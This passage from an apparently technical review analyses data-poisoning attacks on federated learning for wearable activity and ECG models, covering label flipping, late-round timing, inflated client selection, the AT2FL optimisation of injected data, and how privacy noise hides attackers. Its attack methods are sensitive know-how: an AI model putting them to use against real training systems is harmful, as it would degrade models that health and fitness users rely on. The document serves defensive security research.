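A source-to-target flip can do more damage between classes that the model rarely confuses, contrary to what the earlier argument about ambiguous windows would predict. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested flips on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, their model misclassified 200 dogs as cats but only 16 aeroplanes as birds. Yet relabelling aeroplanes as birds did the most damage in most of their comparisons, and clothing images gave a similar result. The gradient may explain this. If the model already gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 for some dog, the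 wrong label "cat" produces only a moderate update to the weights, whereas a label with a probability near zero produces a nearly maximal one.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, made the opposite choice, relabelling handwritten 5s as 8s because their model already recognised 5s least accurately and often mistook them for 8s. With five malicious clients out of twenty, averaging rules designed to resist attacks worked when clients had similar data but failed when their data differed. The failure is more relevant to wearables because wearers' data differ, but it doesn't show which pairs of activities are most vulnerable.

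### Why late rounds matter most

Tolpegin and colleagues ran 200 rounds of training with 50 clients, of which the server picked five each round. The training data were divided evenly at random, so malicious clients held the same share of every class as they did of the whole dataset. When they relabelled dogs as cats, the model's recall on dogs (the share of dogs it recognised) fell by these amounts, averaged over ten runs:

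| Malicious clients | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of recall on dogs, in points | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |

When 40% of clients flipped labels, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Most of the harm was to the two classes involved. Across three CIFAR-10 label-flipping attacks by 10% of clients, recall on the source class fell by about six points, while the total change in the eight uninvolved classes was at most 0.34 points.

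A loss of 25 points with 20% malicious clients is much more than the ideal calculation predicts, probably in large part because each round uses so few clients. If ten of the 50 clients are malicious and the server picks five at random, about a quarter of rounds include at least two attackers, and about one in twenty has an attacker majority. The model gets worse in those rounds and recovers in others. When a round had three or four more malicious clients than the previous one, recall on the source class could drop by 40 to 60 points.

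An attack early in training has little lasting effect because the model recovers quickly. When Tolpegin and colleagues limited malicious clients to the first 75 rounds, the final model was about as good as one trained without an attack, though a few runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover. When the attack began at round 75 and continued to the end, recall fluctuated and the final model could be substantially worse.

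Label flipping does much more damage when at least one malicious client takes part in the last round of training. Compared with runs whose last round included none, recall on the source class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on clothing images. By then honest clients have little left to correct and send small updates, while malicious clients' updates remain large because the flipped labels still differ sharply from the model's predictions.

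An attacker can raise the odds of its devices being selected by making them available more often than other people's. When few honest devices are charging on wi-fi, the attacker's devices can fill more of the places in a round. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated attacks in which malicious clients made up 60% to 90% of selections in the later rounds, as long as there were enough of them to fill the places. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, recall on the source class could fall by more than 20 points. A large fleet gives some protection, because a handful of malicious devices can't fill much of a round with hundreds of places, however often they are online.

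A wearable model that keeps training after release has no final round, and its users receive whichever version is current. The size of the swings in accuracy between rounds therefore matters more to them than final accuracy.

### Two experiments on the same activity data

The clearest test on wearable data comes from Cao and colleagues, who measured plain FedAvg as a baseline for their own defence. They trained a logistic regression model on UCI HAR, with six of its thirty volunteers as malicious clients. They used 75% of each person's windows for training and the rest for testing. In each of 1,000 rounds, every client took one training step on a batch of 32 windows. The six attackers relabelled all their training windows with the fixed map.

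The share of misclassified windows rose from 3% to 17%. Unlucky client selection can't explain the increase, because all thirty clients took part in every round. The attackers' share of the weight was also close to 20%. The volunteers contributed similar amounts of data, so any six of them would hold between about 16% and 24%.

On five image datasets, the same attack by the same proportion of clients raised FedAvg's error by only two to five points. HAR was the only dataset in the study with real people as clients and the only one with a linear model. Either difference could explain why its error rose more. A linear model has one set of weights per activity and may handle contradictory labels less well than a deep network.

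Cao and colleagues held back a quarter of every client's windows for testing, so about a fifth of the test windows would belong to the six attackers, unless the experiment left them out. If the model learned the attackers' movements together with their wrong labels, many of the extra errors would be on the attackers' own windows, and the figure of 0.17 would overstate the harm to honest users. Separate error rates for honest and malicious users would show whether this happened.

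Even so, an error rate of 0.17 means the federated model was 83% accurate. Shahid and colleagues reported accuracies of 27% to 45% with 20% of UCI HAR's labels flipped at random, a milder pattern than the fixed map. The federated result is therefore another reason to doubt the large drop in accuracy they reported.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, found no measurable harm from label flipping on the same data. With FedAvg, the error was 0.04 with and without the attack. They too used logistic regression, 1,000 rounds, the 75/25 split, 20% malicious clients and the same learning rate. Their system has no server, so each client exchanges models with 15 neighbours and averages what it receives.

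The most likely reason for the difference is the number of labels changed. On HAR, Fang and colleagues changed only class 3 to class 5 (sitting to lying down if the numbering starts at zero, or walking downstairs to standing if it starts at one). This changed about 3% of all training labels, compared with about 20% in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

Overall error is also a poor measure of such a narrow attack. If the model misclassified an extra 6% of the windows for one of six activities, overall error would rise by only one percentage point, and rounding could hide part of that. The result shows that the model remained accurate overall, but recall on class 3 may have fallen somewhat.

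The lack of a server may also have helped keep the error low. Each client gave half the weight to its own model and half to the average of its neighbours, of whom about three in fifteen would be malicious. Malicious models therefore made up about a tenth of each new model instead of a fifth, although they could also influence it indirectly through honest neighbours. Fang and colleagues reported the error of the honest client with the worst model, which should make the attack look more harmful, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the low error.

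Results on their other datasets depended heavily on how the data was divided among clients. Relabelling one digit as another left the error on handwritten digits at 0.10 in the default setup. When each client held only three of the ten digits, the same flip by the same number of clients raised the error from 0.10 to 0.18, nearly as large an increase as if the model had misclassified every image of one digit. This fits the rare-class argument, because so few clients held each digit that the attackers could have held a large share of one. On UCI HAR, where everyone performed every activity, six attackers can't hold most of any class.

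### Heartbeats and a divided model

*Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025) tested label flipping in a design where labels leave the client, unlike in the studies so far. Split federated learning divides a neural network in two so that a small device has less to compute. The client runs the first few layers and sends their output to the server together with the labels. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and returns the gradients that the client needs to update its part. A second server averages the clients' parts using FedAvg. Because clients send their labels, wrong labels enter the first server's training directly, much as they do when data are collected centrally.

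Zahir-Ismail and Shukla trained models to classify heartbeats in ECG recordings as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormality. They took 26,490 beats from a standard public collection of 48 half-hour recordings and divided a random half of them equally among only five clients for training. Their attack levels of 20% and 40% therefore correspond to one and two malicious clients.

They compared three attacks:

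- In the untargeted attack, a malicious client gives all its beats a single label, that of the class the model recognises best. The general description speaks of random flips, but the experiment used the all-to-one rule.
- In the targeted attack, the client relabels the class that the model recognises best as the one it recognises second best.
- In the distance-based attack, the client again relabels one class. To choose the new label, it measures the Euclidean distance between examples of that class and examples of other classes, finds the one farthest away, and uses its label. The idea is that a label belonging to a very different signal should mislead the model more.

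Accuracy was about 88.9% without an attack. The table shows how accuracy under attack varied with the number of the network's six layers that ran on the client.

| Layers on the client | Malicious clients | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 86.99% | 88.23% | 87.99% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 33.87% | 83.19% | 76.67% |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 75.00% | 87.42% | 79.77% |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 26.50% | 82.62% | 75.46% |

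In the most striking result, untargeted label flipping by two malicious clients out of five cut the model's accuracy from 88.87% to 33.87%, a loss of 55 percentage points. The paper reports this as a 61.89% drop, which is the loss divided by the original accuracy. With one malicious client, the same model lost less than two percentage points.

The arithmetic of the all-to-one rule explains why the second attacker matters so much more than the first. Suppose a share $s$ of the data carries the attacker's label. For a particular kind of beat, let $a$ be the probability of its true class in clean data and $b$ the probability of the attacker's class. After the attack, the true label has a share of $(1-s)\,a$ and the attacker's label has $(1-s)\,b + s$. The true label remains more common only if

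$$a - b > \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

With one malicious client in five, the right-hand side is 0.25, so when only two classes are plausible, a beat keeps its correct label if the clean data give that label a probability above 62.5%. With two malicious clients, the right-hand side is 0.67 and the threshold rises to about 83%, so many beats that are classified correctly with one malicious client will be misclassified. With half the data relabelled, no beat would keep its correct label.

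This probably isn't the whole explanation. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla ran the same attacks on handwritten digits with ten clients, and when four of them were malicious, the untargeted attack lowered accuracy only from about 96.5% to 89.9% or 86.1%, depending on the split. Digits may be easier to tell apart, but the gap between the two tasks is very large. The paper reports one accuracy for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so some of the differences between the two ECG splits may be due to chance. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla explain the differences by arguing that a client that runs more layers gives the attacker more room to do harm.

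The distance-based attack did more damage than the targeted one in every ECG setting, although both relabel only one class. This agrees with Tolpegin and colleagues' finding that easily confused classes are not necessarily the best targets. One printed accuracy, 76.67%, doesn't match the printed loss of 11.48%, which would give 78.67%, but the distance-based attack does more damage on either figure. The distance-based attack relies on a single farthest example, so one noisy recording could decide the target class.

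The server in a split design receives the labels, so it could check them. In this experiment, each honest client had an equal random sample of beats, so a client that reported only one type would stand out. It might not stand out among real patients, because someone with a healthy heart produces almost only normal beats. A malicious client that labelled every beat "normal" would send nearly the same labels as a healthy user.

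## Differential privacy and poisoned labels

Except in split designs, federated learning is supposed to keep labels on the device, but a server can often infer them from the updates clients send. Many designs therefore limit the size of these updates and add random noise to them. This changes how much harm poisoned labels do and makes the clients that use them harder to find.

### How an update reveals its labels

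Besides its weights, a classifier usually has one constant, or bias, for each activity. Over a batch of windows, the gradient of each bias is the average probability the model gave that activity minus the share of windows with that label. An untrained model of six activities gives each a probability of about 1/6. If every window in the batch is labelled "walking", the gradient is about −0.83 for walking and +0.17 for the other five, and the server can work out each label's share by subtracting its gradient from 1/6. Training makes this calculation less exact, but a negative gradient still shows that the label is present, because a probability can't be negative.

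In *Label Leakage in Federated Inertial-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bock, Hopp and colleagues (2025) tested five attacks of this kind by a server that follows the training protocol but tries to recover clients' labels. They used two datasets, WEAR, with 18 people doing outdoor sports, and Wetlab, with 22 people wearing a wrist sensor while extracting DNA in a laboratory. The table shows the share of labels recovered, averaged over classes, for the three attacks that use the bias gradients.

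| Order of windows in a batch | WEAR, untrained model | WEAR, trained model | Wetlab, untrained model | Wetlab, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 98.6% | 80.7% | 81.7% | 70.8% |
| Shuffled | 48.5% | 71.2% | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| Equal number per class | 70.1% | 71.0% | 68.3% | 65.9% |

The abstract's figure of well above 90% on both datasets describes the most successful attacks and settings. Batches in recorded order leak most because 100 overlapping one-second windows cover less than a minute, during which the wearer is usually doing one thing. This applies to a fitness tracker that sends an update straight after a run. Bock and colleagues recommend waiting until the device has recorded a mix of activities and then shuffling the data.

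Updates can also reveal who took part in training. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* credits Presotto and colleagues with the first study of this risk in activity recognition. In *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (2024), a malicious server inferred membership in the training data with 92% accuracy in tests on five datasets.

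### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, adding or changing a record can make an outcome at most 1.65 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 13$, the factor is about 440,000, so the formal guarantee is nearly meaningless, although the noise may still hinder real attacks.

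The usual method for training neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In each training step, the device does the following:

1. It picks a random batch of about $b$ examples and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length $C$ by computing $\bar{g}_i = g_i / \max(1, \|g_i\|/C)$. If $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
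3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, and divides by the batch size:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_i \bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

4. It moves the model a small step against $\tilde{g}$.

Clipping has to happen before noise is added because noise can hide a record only if the record's influence has a known limit. The multiplier $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise relative to that limit. Each training step reveals a little more about the records, so a longer run needs more noise per step to stay within the same total $\varepsilon$.

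Bock and colleagues found that clipping alone did little to stop label leakage, because it multiplies every entry of a gradient by the same factor and so leaves negative entries negative. Noise alone helped somewhat, but two attacks still recovered more than 60% of labels from trained models when batches were in recorded order. Only clipping and noise together worked well on such batches. Even then, the attacks judged whether each class was present with more than 50% accuracy, and one reached 80% on Wetlab. The leakage is smaller than these figures suggest, since calling every class absent would score 90% on a batch that contains one class out of ten. The experiment tested single batches and did not calculate $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't show how much would leak over a full training run under a given privacy guarantee.

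### Who adds the noise, and what it protects

DP-SGD as described above protects one example, but a wearable user contributes hundreds, and the guarantee for a group of $k$ examples weakens to roughly $k\varepsilon$. For a volunteer in UCI HAR with 343 windows, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 per window becomes about 170 for the whole person. Because the windows overlap, most readings appear in two examples, which weakens the protection of even a single moment.

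To protect a whole client, the system clips and adds noise to the complete update instead. Flower's *Differential Privacy*, a documentation page for a federated learning framework, lists both approaches and notes that they protect at different levels. For noise on the update, it gives the standard deviation per parameter as

$$\frac{s\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $s$ is the most that the update can change. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is almost ten times $s$, on every parameter.

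Either the clients or the server can add the noise. If the server adds it, users have to trust the server with their unprotected updates, but the model needs much less noise. Suppose $m$ clients send clipped updates. If each client adds its own noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, the noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma C/\sqrt{m}$. If the server instead adds the same amount once to the sum, the standard deviation in the average is $\sigma C/m$, which is ten times smaller with 100 clients.

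If clients are supposed to clip their own updates and add noise, an attacker who controls a client's software can skip both steps. A server that clips every update it receives can enforce the clipping limit on all clients. Private averaging also usually gives every client equal weight, so a client gains nothing by overstating how many examples it has.

### The label attack under privacy noise

Shahid, Imteaj, Badsha and Hossain extended the central label attack to federated learning in a 2023 SMARTCOMP conference paper. They built a simulator for wearable activity recognition with differentially private federated training. It varies the privacy level, the poisoning level, and the number of rounds and clients, which they call agents. Mithsara and colleagues cite the paper in their later work on detecting poisoned data.

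These four settings are hard to study one at a time. More agents average out more noise, but they also dilute a fixed number of attackers. More rounds give the model longer to recover from noisy updates, but under a fixed privacy budget each round then needs more noise. When noise and poisoning are both present, either could cause a drop in accuracy. To separate their effects, an experiment has to compare four runs: one with neither, one with noise alone, one with poisoning alone, and one with both. If noise alone lowers accuracy by ten points and poisoning alone does the same, a drop of 25 points with both would mean noise makes the model more vulnerable to poisoning, and a drop of 15 would mean it gives some protection.

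There are reasons to expect either result, because clipping and noise act on poisoned labels in different ways.

### What clipping does to poisoned labels

In an example with two model parameters and five clients, four honest clients each send the update (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The fifth sends (−6, −8), which points the opposite way and is ten times as long. The plain average is (−0.72, −0.96), so one client has reversed the direction of training. If the server clips updates to length 1, the malicious update becomes (−0.6, −0.8) and the average is (0.36, 0.48). The model then moves in the right direction, but only 60% as far as it would without the attack.

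Clipping limits the update's size without changing its direction. A client that only flips its labels may send an update whose length is already 1, which clipping leaves unchanged.

Late in training, clipping individual examples can help more. In the earlier example of walking and sitting, the model settled at 80% confidence when 20% of labels were flipped. Now suppose the device clips each gradient to a tenth of the length of the window's feature vector. A wrong label can then pull with a force of at most 0.1, while a correct one pulls with $1 - p$ as long as that is below 0.1. The two sides balance when

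$$0.8\,(1 - p) = 0.2 \times 0.1,$$

so $p = 0.975$. Before any noise, clipping has raised the model's confidence in the right answer from 80% to 97.5%.

Clipping also shrinks the gradients from correctly labelled windows that the model misclassifies, such as a real fall classified as sitting, because they are about as long as the gradients from mislabelled windows. The model therefore learns rare activities more slowly. If attackers hold most of the fall windows, clipping doesn't help, because the wrong labels still outnumber the right ones.

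### What noise costs

Halder, Sen and Palit (2025), in *GraMFedDHAR*, measured the loss of accuracy from privacy noise with no attack. Thirty people did seven physiotherapy exercises, and each person was one client. These are the federated results for the body-worn sensors:

| Sensor | No noise | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 84.6% | 72.1% | 64.3% |
| Thigh | 97.9% | 94.6% | 91.3% |
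| Wrist and thigh | 99.1% | 96.4% | 92.8% |

The wrist sensor, the closest to a smartwatch, lost 20 points at the stronger privacy setting. Adding a thigh sensor removed most of the loss, though few people would wear one. In Cao and colleagues' experiment on UCI HAR, the loss was 14 points when six of thirty clients were malicious. The comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ, but a privacy setting can evidently do as much damage as a label-flipping attack.

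Accuracy fell more for some exercises than for others. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the model confused subtle movements such as pelvic tilts with more dominant ones, so an operator who sees a model stop recognizing one activity can't assume that poisoning is the cause. Letting more clients take part in each round recovered much of the accuracy under strong privacy. Halder and colleagues say the guarantee covers whole users, but they also say they trained with DP-SGD, which normally covers single examples, so it is unclear which of these the values of $\varepsilon$ protect.

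Noise can, in principle, limit poisoning too. *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that differential privacy shields a model when an attacker can change only a few data points. If the training procedure protects whole clients, the definition of differential privacy implies that $k$ malicious clients can make a bad outcome at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times as likely, ignoring $\delta$. Suppose training produces an unusable fall detector 1% of the time without an attack. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one malicious client can raise that to at most 1.65%, and six can raise it to at most about 20%. With ten, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees any protection.

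This protection depends on the server enforcing the clipping and adding the noise. It is much weaker if the guarantee covers single examples, because a malicious client can change hundreds of them. At the values of $\varepsilon$ that leave a wrist-based model usable, the protection holds only when there are very few attackers.

### Why noise hides the attacker

Noise that averages to zero makes it harder to tell which clients poisoned their labels, but it doesn't cancel the poisoning. For example, suppose that honest clients training the 198-parameter model from Sozinov and colleagues all send the same update of length 1, malicious clients send its exact opposite, and every client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each parameter. The noise on one update is then about 14 times as long as the update itself.

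Two honest updates are about 19.9 apart, while an honest and a malicious update are about 20.0 apart. These distances vary by about 1 from pair to pair, so a server that compares updates can't tell which client is malicious. Averaging 1,000 such updates cuts the length of the noise to 0.44. If 20% of the clients are malicious, the average still has length 0.6 in the honest direction, so the model can still learn, but the poisoning also keeps its full effect.

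A server that knows who sent each update could average one client's updates over many rounds to detect a malicious direction. Random client selection slows this detection, and anonymous updates prevent it.

Studies have found that noise reduces the difference between honest and malicious clients, but their results differ on how much this matters. *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?* describes label-flipping tests on network traffic and handwritten digits with ten clients, up to three of them malicious. The server grouped clients by how far their updates lay from the average. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap between malicious and honest clients fell by 48% on one traffic dataset and 81% on the other. The server could still identify the malicious clients, though only barely when just 5% of a malicious client's data was poisoned.

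The paper argues that noise matters less in larger models, but its calculation divides each distance by the number of parameters. This shrinks the real difference between clients along with the noise, so the result doesn't show that attackers are easier to find in large models. Every client in these tests had a random sample of the same data. Data from different wearers vary much more, so less noise is enough to make honest and malicious updates overlap.

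Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested defences on images and text in *Your Privacy My Cloak*. They found that the defences removed poisoned updates containing the noise required for differential privacy about as often as they removed honest updates. Several defences could identify poisoned updates that lacked this noise.

Attackers can seriously damage a model while obeying the privacy rules. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), two of twenty clients trained to increase the model's errors while still clipping their gradients and adding the required noise. With plain averaging and $\varepsilon = 13$, the error rose from 5% to 85% on handwritten digits and from 22% to 56% on clothing images.

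These attackers altered gradients instead of flipping labels, so the figures are not estimates for mislabelled activity data. They do reveal a weakness in clipping individual examples, which limits each training step but not the sum of many steps. Wang and colleagues' procedure lets malicious clients make a different number of training passes from honest ones, which may explain part of the damage. A server can limit the sum by clipping each client's complete update as well.

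A poisoned private training run is also hard to repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that once clients have used up their privacy budgets, the server can't readily ask them to train again. An operator that discovers flipped labels after the last round may have to accept weaker privacy for its existing users or recruit new users.

### Honest clients who look like attackers

A server that removes unusual updates may remove those from the clients that chose the most privacy. By the formula above, a client that chooses $\varepsilon = 0.2$ adds four times as much noise as one that chooses 0.8, so its updates lie much farther from other clients' updates, even if all its labels are correct.

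Roy, Lekssays and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Private, Fair and Secure Collaborative Learning Framework for Human Activity Recognition*. Their framework lets each user choose a privacy level and adds noise to that user's updates accordingly. A selection step then decides which clients contribute, and is meant to keep malicious clients out while giving honest clients with noisy updates fair access to the shared model. They demonstrated the framework on an activity recognition dataset and assessed its privacy, accuracy and fairness.

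When clients can request stronger privacy, a malicious client can request it too. If the server tolerates more noise from clients who do, an attacker can use the request to avoid scrutiny. If the server gives those clients less weight, the attacker loses influence, but so do honest users who value their privacy. These users may well include people with medical conditions that affect how they move, whose data the model needs most. Clipping every client's update to the same maximum length before averaging is a reasonable minimum, since the server doesn't have to guess which noisy clients are honest.

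### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation instead protects updates by hiding each one from the server and revealing only their sum. In the simplest version, two clients agree on a random number for each parameter. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds the two together, so the server gets the exact sum.

Chu (2026), writing about recognizing sports movements, says that federated systems need differential privacy, secure aggregation and robust aggregation. The last two conflict in their basic forms, because most robust rules compare individual updates and secure aggregation hides them. Suppose thirty clients would each send the same update $g$, but one flips all its labels and sends $-g$. The server gets a sum of $28g$ instead of $30g$, which it would also get if every client had sent a slightly smaller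 update.

The server also can't clip individual updates if it can't see them, so it has to rely on clients to clip their own. A client can use a cryptographic proof to show that its update is within the length limit without revealing the update, but this requires extra computation on the device. A client with flipped labels and an ordinary-sized update would still pass that check. Another compromise is to add up updates in small groups and compare the group totals. Smaller groups make a malicious client easier to notice, but each total reveals more about the people in it.

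## Computing the most damaging poison data for linked personal models

An attacker can leave the labels unchanged and compute sensor readings that do as much harm as possible. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, tried this on UCI HAR with a method called AT2FL. The system they attacked gives each user a personal model and links the models of similar users, so their experiment measures both how much damage the poison does and how far it spreads from one person's model to another's.

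### Personal models that influence one another

FedAvg gives everyone the same model, which suits some wearers badly. Training each person's model separately avoids that problem but makes no use of other people's data. Smith, Chiang and colleagues (2017), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a compromise in which each device has its own model and the system learns which models should resemble each other. For $m$ users, training minimises

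$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} L(D_\ell;\, w_\ell) + \lambda_1 \sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Omega_{jk}\, (w_j \cdot w_k) + \lambda_2 \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \|w_\ell\|^2.$$

- $L(D_\ell;\, w_\ell)$ is the loss of user $\ell$'s model, with weights $w_\ell$, on $D_\ell$, that user's own windows.
- $\Omega$ is the relationship matrix, whose entry $\Omega_{jk}$ links the models of users $j$ and $k$.
- $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the links, and $\lambda_2$ penalises large weights.

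With two users and $\Omega = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$, the double sum equals $\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$, so training pulls the two models together. If the off-diagonal entries are zero, the models don't affect each other. The devices update their weights while $\Omega$ stays fixed, and the server then recalculates $\Omega$ from the weights without needing sensor data.

Smith and colleagues tested linear models on two sets of body-worn sensor data. The models were used to distinguish sitting from the other five activities in UCI HAR, and eating from everything else in recordings from 38 people wearing Google Glass. The table gives the error rates, averaged over ten random splits.

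| Training | UCI HAR | Google Glass |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 2.23% | 5.34% |
| A separate model for each person | 1.34% | 4.92% |
| Linked personal models | 0.46% | 2.02% |

On both datasets, the linked models had less than half the error of separately trained models. The random splits probably make all three methods look more accurate on UCI HAR than they are, because its windows overlap and some test windows share readings with training windows. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) notes that the linking method needs every client in every round and doesn't work for deep networks.

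### A training problem inside an attack problem

In AT2FL, the attacker adds windows to the training data of some users in order to harm a chosen set of target users. The attacker wants the injected windows that make the target users' models as bad as possible after the system has trained on the clean and injected data together. Leaving out scaling constants, the problem is

$$\max_{\hat D}\ \sum_{t \in T} L(D_t;\, w_t) \quad \text{where} \quad (W,\Omega) = \arg\min_{W,\,\Omega}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} L(D_\ell \cup \hat D_\ell;\, w_\ell) + R(W,\Omega).$$

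Here $W$ is all the users' weights, $T$ is the set of target users, $D_\ell$ is user $\ell$'s clean data, $\hat D_\ell$ is the data the attacker adds to it, and $R$ is the two penalty terms above. This version causes errors of any kind. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that in a targeted attack the outer step also minimises a loss, because the attacker wants the model to fit chosen wrong answers.

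Two-level attacks began with centrally stored data. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the early ones had to solve the inner training problem exactly, which restricted them to simple models. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to linked models trained in one place, and Sun and colleagues adapted it to models trained on separate devices.

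The ideal label-flipping attack that Shahid and colleagues described has the same two-level structure, but labels can't change gradually, so the attacker has to try combinations. Sensor features can change gradually, which lets AT2FL improve them step by step:

1. Start with random injected windows and fix their labels.
2. Run a step of federated training on the clean and injected data.
3. For each injected window, calculate which small change in its features would most increase the target users' loss.
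4. Change the features in that direction. If the feature vector is now longer than a set limit, shrink it to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The third step is manageable because the models are linear. Each user's weights are then a weighted sum of everyone's training windows:

$$w_t = \sum_{s} K_{ts} \sum_i \alpha_s^i\, x_s^i.$$

Here $x_s^i$ is the feature vector of user $s$'s $i$-th window. In the sitting task, $\alpha_s^i$ is positive for windows labelled "sitting", negative for the others, and zero for windows that the model already classifies correctly by more than the required margin. The number $K_{ts}$ comes from the relationship matrix and measures how strongly user $s$'s data affect user $t$'s model. It is normally largest when $s$ and $t$ are the same person, so poison should do the most harm to the model of the user whose data contain it.

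### Direct and indirect harm on UCI HAR

Sun and colleagues used the same sitting task as Smith and colleagues and chose 15 of the 30 volunteers at random as targets. They compared three attacks:

- A direct attack injects windows into the target users' own data.
- An indirect attack injects them only into other users' data, and relies on the links between models to reach the targets.
- A hybrid attack injects them into some targets and some other users.

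Each attack poisoned 15 people's data by injecting extra windows, numbering 20% of each person's clean data. For a volunteer with 343 windows, that would be at most 69 extra. The table gives the mean error over ten runs, with standard errors in brackets. The middle column shows the error when the attacker picked the injected windows at random instead of optimising them.

| Attack | Random windows | Optimised windows |
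|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.28% (0.71) | 29.42% (2.96) |
| Hybrid | 3.17% (0.69) | 17.83% (2.75) |
| Indirect | 2.89% (0.83) | 3.44% (0.34) |

Without an attack, the error was 2.59%, with a standard error of 0.84. The direct attack made the models less accurate than a model that always answered "not sitting", which would be wrong only about 17% of the time because about one window in six shows sitting. The indirect attack raised the error by 0.85 points, about the size of the standard error, so the true effect could be close to zero. When Sun and colleagues varied the injected data from 5% to 40% of the clean data, larger amounts generally did more harm.

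The hybrid attack's error looks like a mixture of the direct and indirect attacks' errors. Sun and colleagues drew its 15 poisoned users at random from all 30, so on average about half the targets had poison in their own data. If those targets had the direct attack's error and the rest had the indirect attack's, the average would be 16.4%, close to the measured 17.83%. This suggests that nearly all the harm was to people whose own data the attacker could change.

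This is reassuring about attacks through other people's devices, because half the users carried optimised poison and the rest were barely affected. In Cao and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, where everyone shared one model, six label-flipping clients out of thirty raised the error by 14 points. The comparison is loose, because the attackers in that experiment relabelled all their windows and the model had to distinguish six activities.

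The direct attack is a less realistic threat to federated learning. Someone who can add training windows to a victim's watch, for example through malware, may also be able to replace its model. The result mainly shows how sensitive a linear personal model is to its own training data. The injected windows made up only a sixth of each victim's data, too few to outweigh the honest labels if they had resembled ordinary windows. But a linear model uses one set of weights for all inputs, so a few extreme windows can shift its decisions across all of them.

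### Why indirect harm might be larger elsewhere

The links between models in this experiment may have been too weak to spread much poison. Sun and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.001 for every dataset, whereas Smith and colleagues tuned their penalty for each model. On the same task without poisoning, Sun and colleagues' linked models had an error of 2.59%, compared with 0.46% for Smith and colleagues' linked models and 1.34% for their separate ones. Differences in how the two groups split the data could explain part of that gap, but it also suggests that Sun and colleagues' models learned little from each other, which would limit how much poisoned data in one model affects the others.

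A one-parameter example shows who would be most exposed. Suppose a user's own $n$ windows favour the value $a$, and a link worth $c$ windows pulls the parameter towards a neighbour's value $u$. With a squared loss, the parameter settles at

$$\frac{n\,a + c\,u}{n + c}.$$

If $c = 10$, the neighbour contributes about 4% of the final value for a user with 250 windows, but half for a user with ten. New wearers, who benefit most from linked training, would therefore be the easiest to harm indirectly. The experiment couldn't show this because the volunteers in UCI HAR all had hundreds of windows with clean labels.

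Sun and colleagues' other datasets give mixed evidence on how correlations between targets and attackers affect the indirect attack. The attack raised the error from 5.68% to 7.43% on a land-mine detection task in which targets and attackers were highly correlated. They attribute the difference from other datasets to the strength of the correlations. Yet weak correlations evidently don't guarantee safety, since the indirect attack also raised the prediction error for motor symptoms from 4.13 to 6.87 (on the scale of the symptom score) on Parkinson's disease data, where they describe the correlations as weak.

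The test probably also makes AT2FL look more dangerous than it would be in practice. To compute the injected windows, the attacker needs the target users' windows and labels, their current models and the relationship matrix. An indirect attacker has none of these, since the windows stay on the victims' devices and the server holds the matrix. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) similarly objects that most data poisoning attacks assume prior knowledge of the entire training set.

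AT2FL also changes the 561 computed features instead of the raw readings, and limits only the overall length of the feature vector. The features of a real window constrain each other (for example, a signal's average can't exceed its maximum), so the optimised vector may describe a movement that no sensor could record. Malicious software could still insert that vector, but the software could then also alter the update directly.

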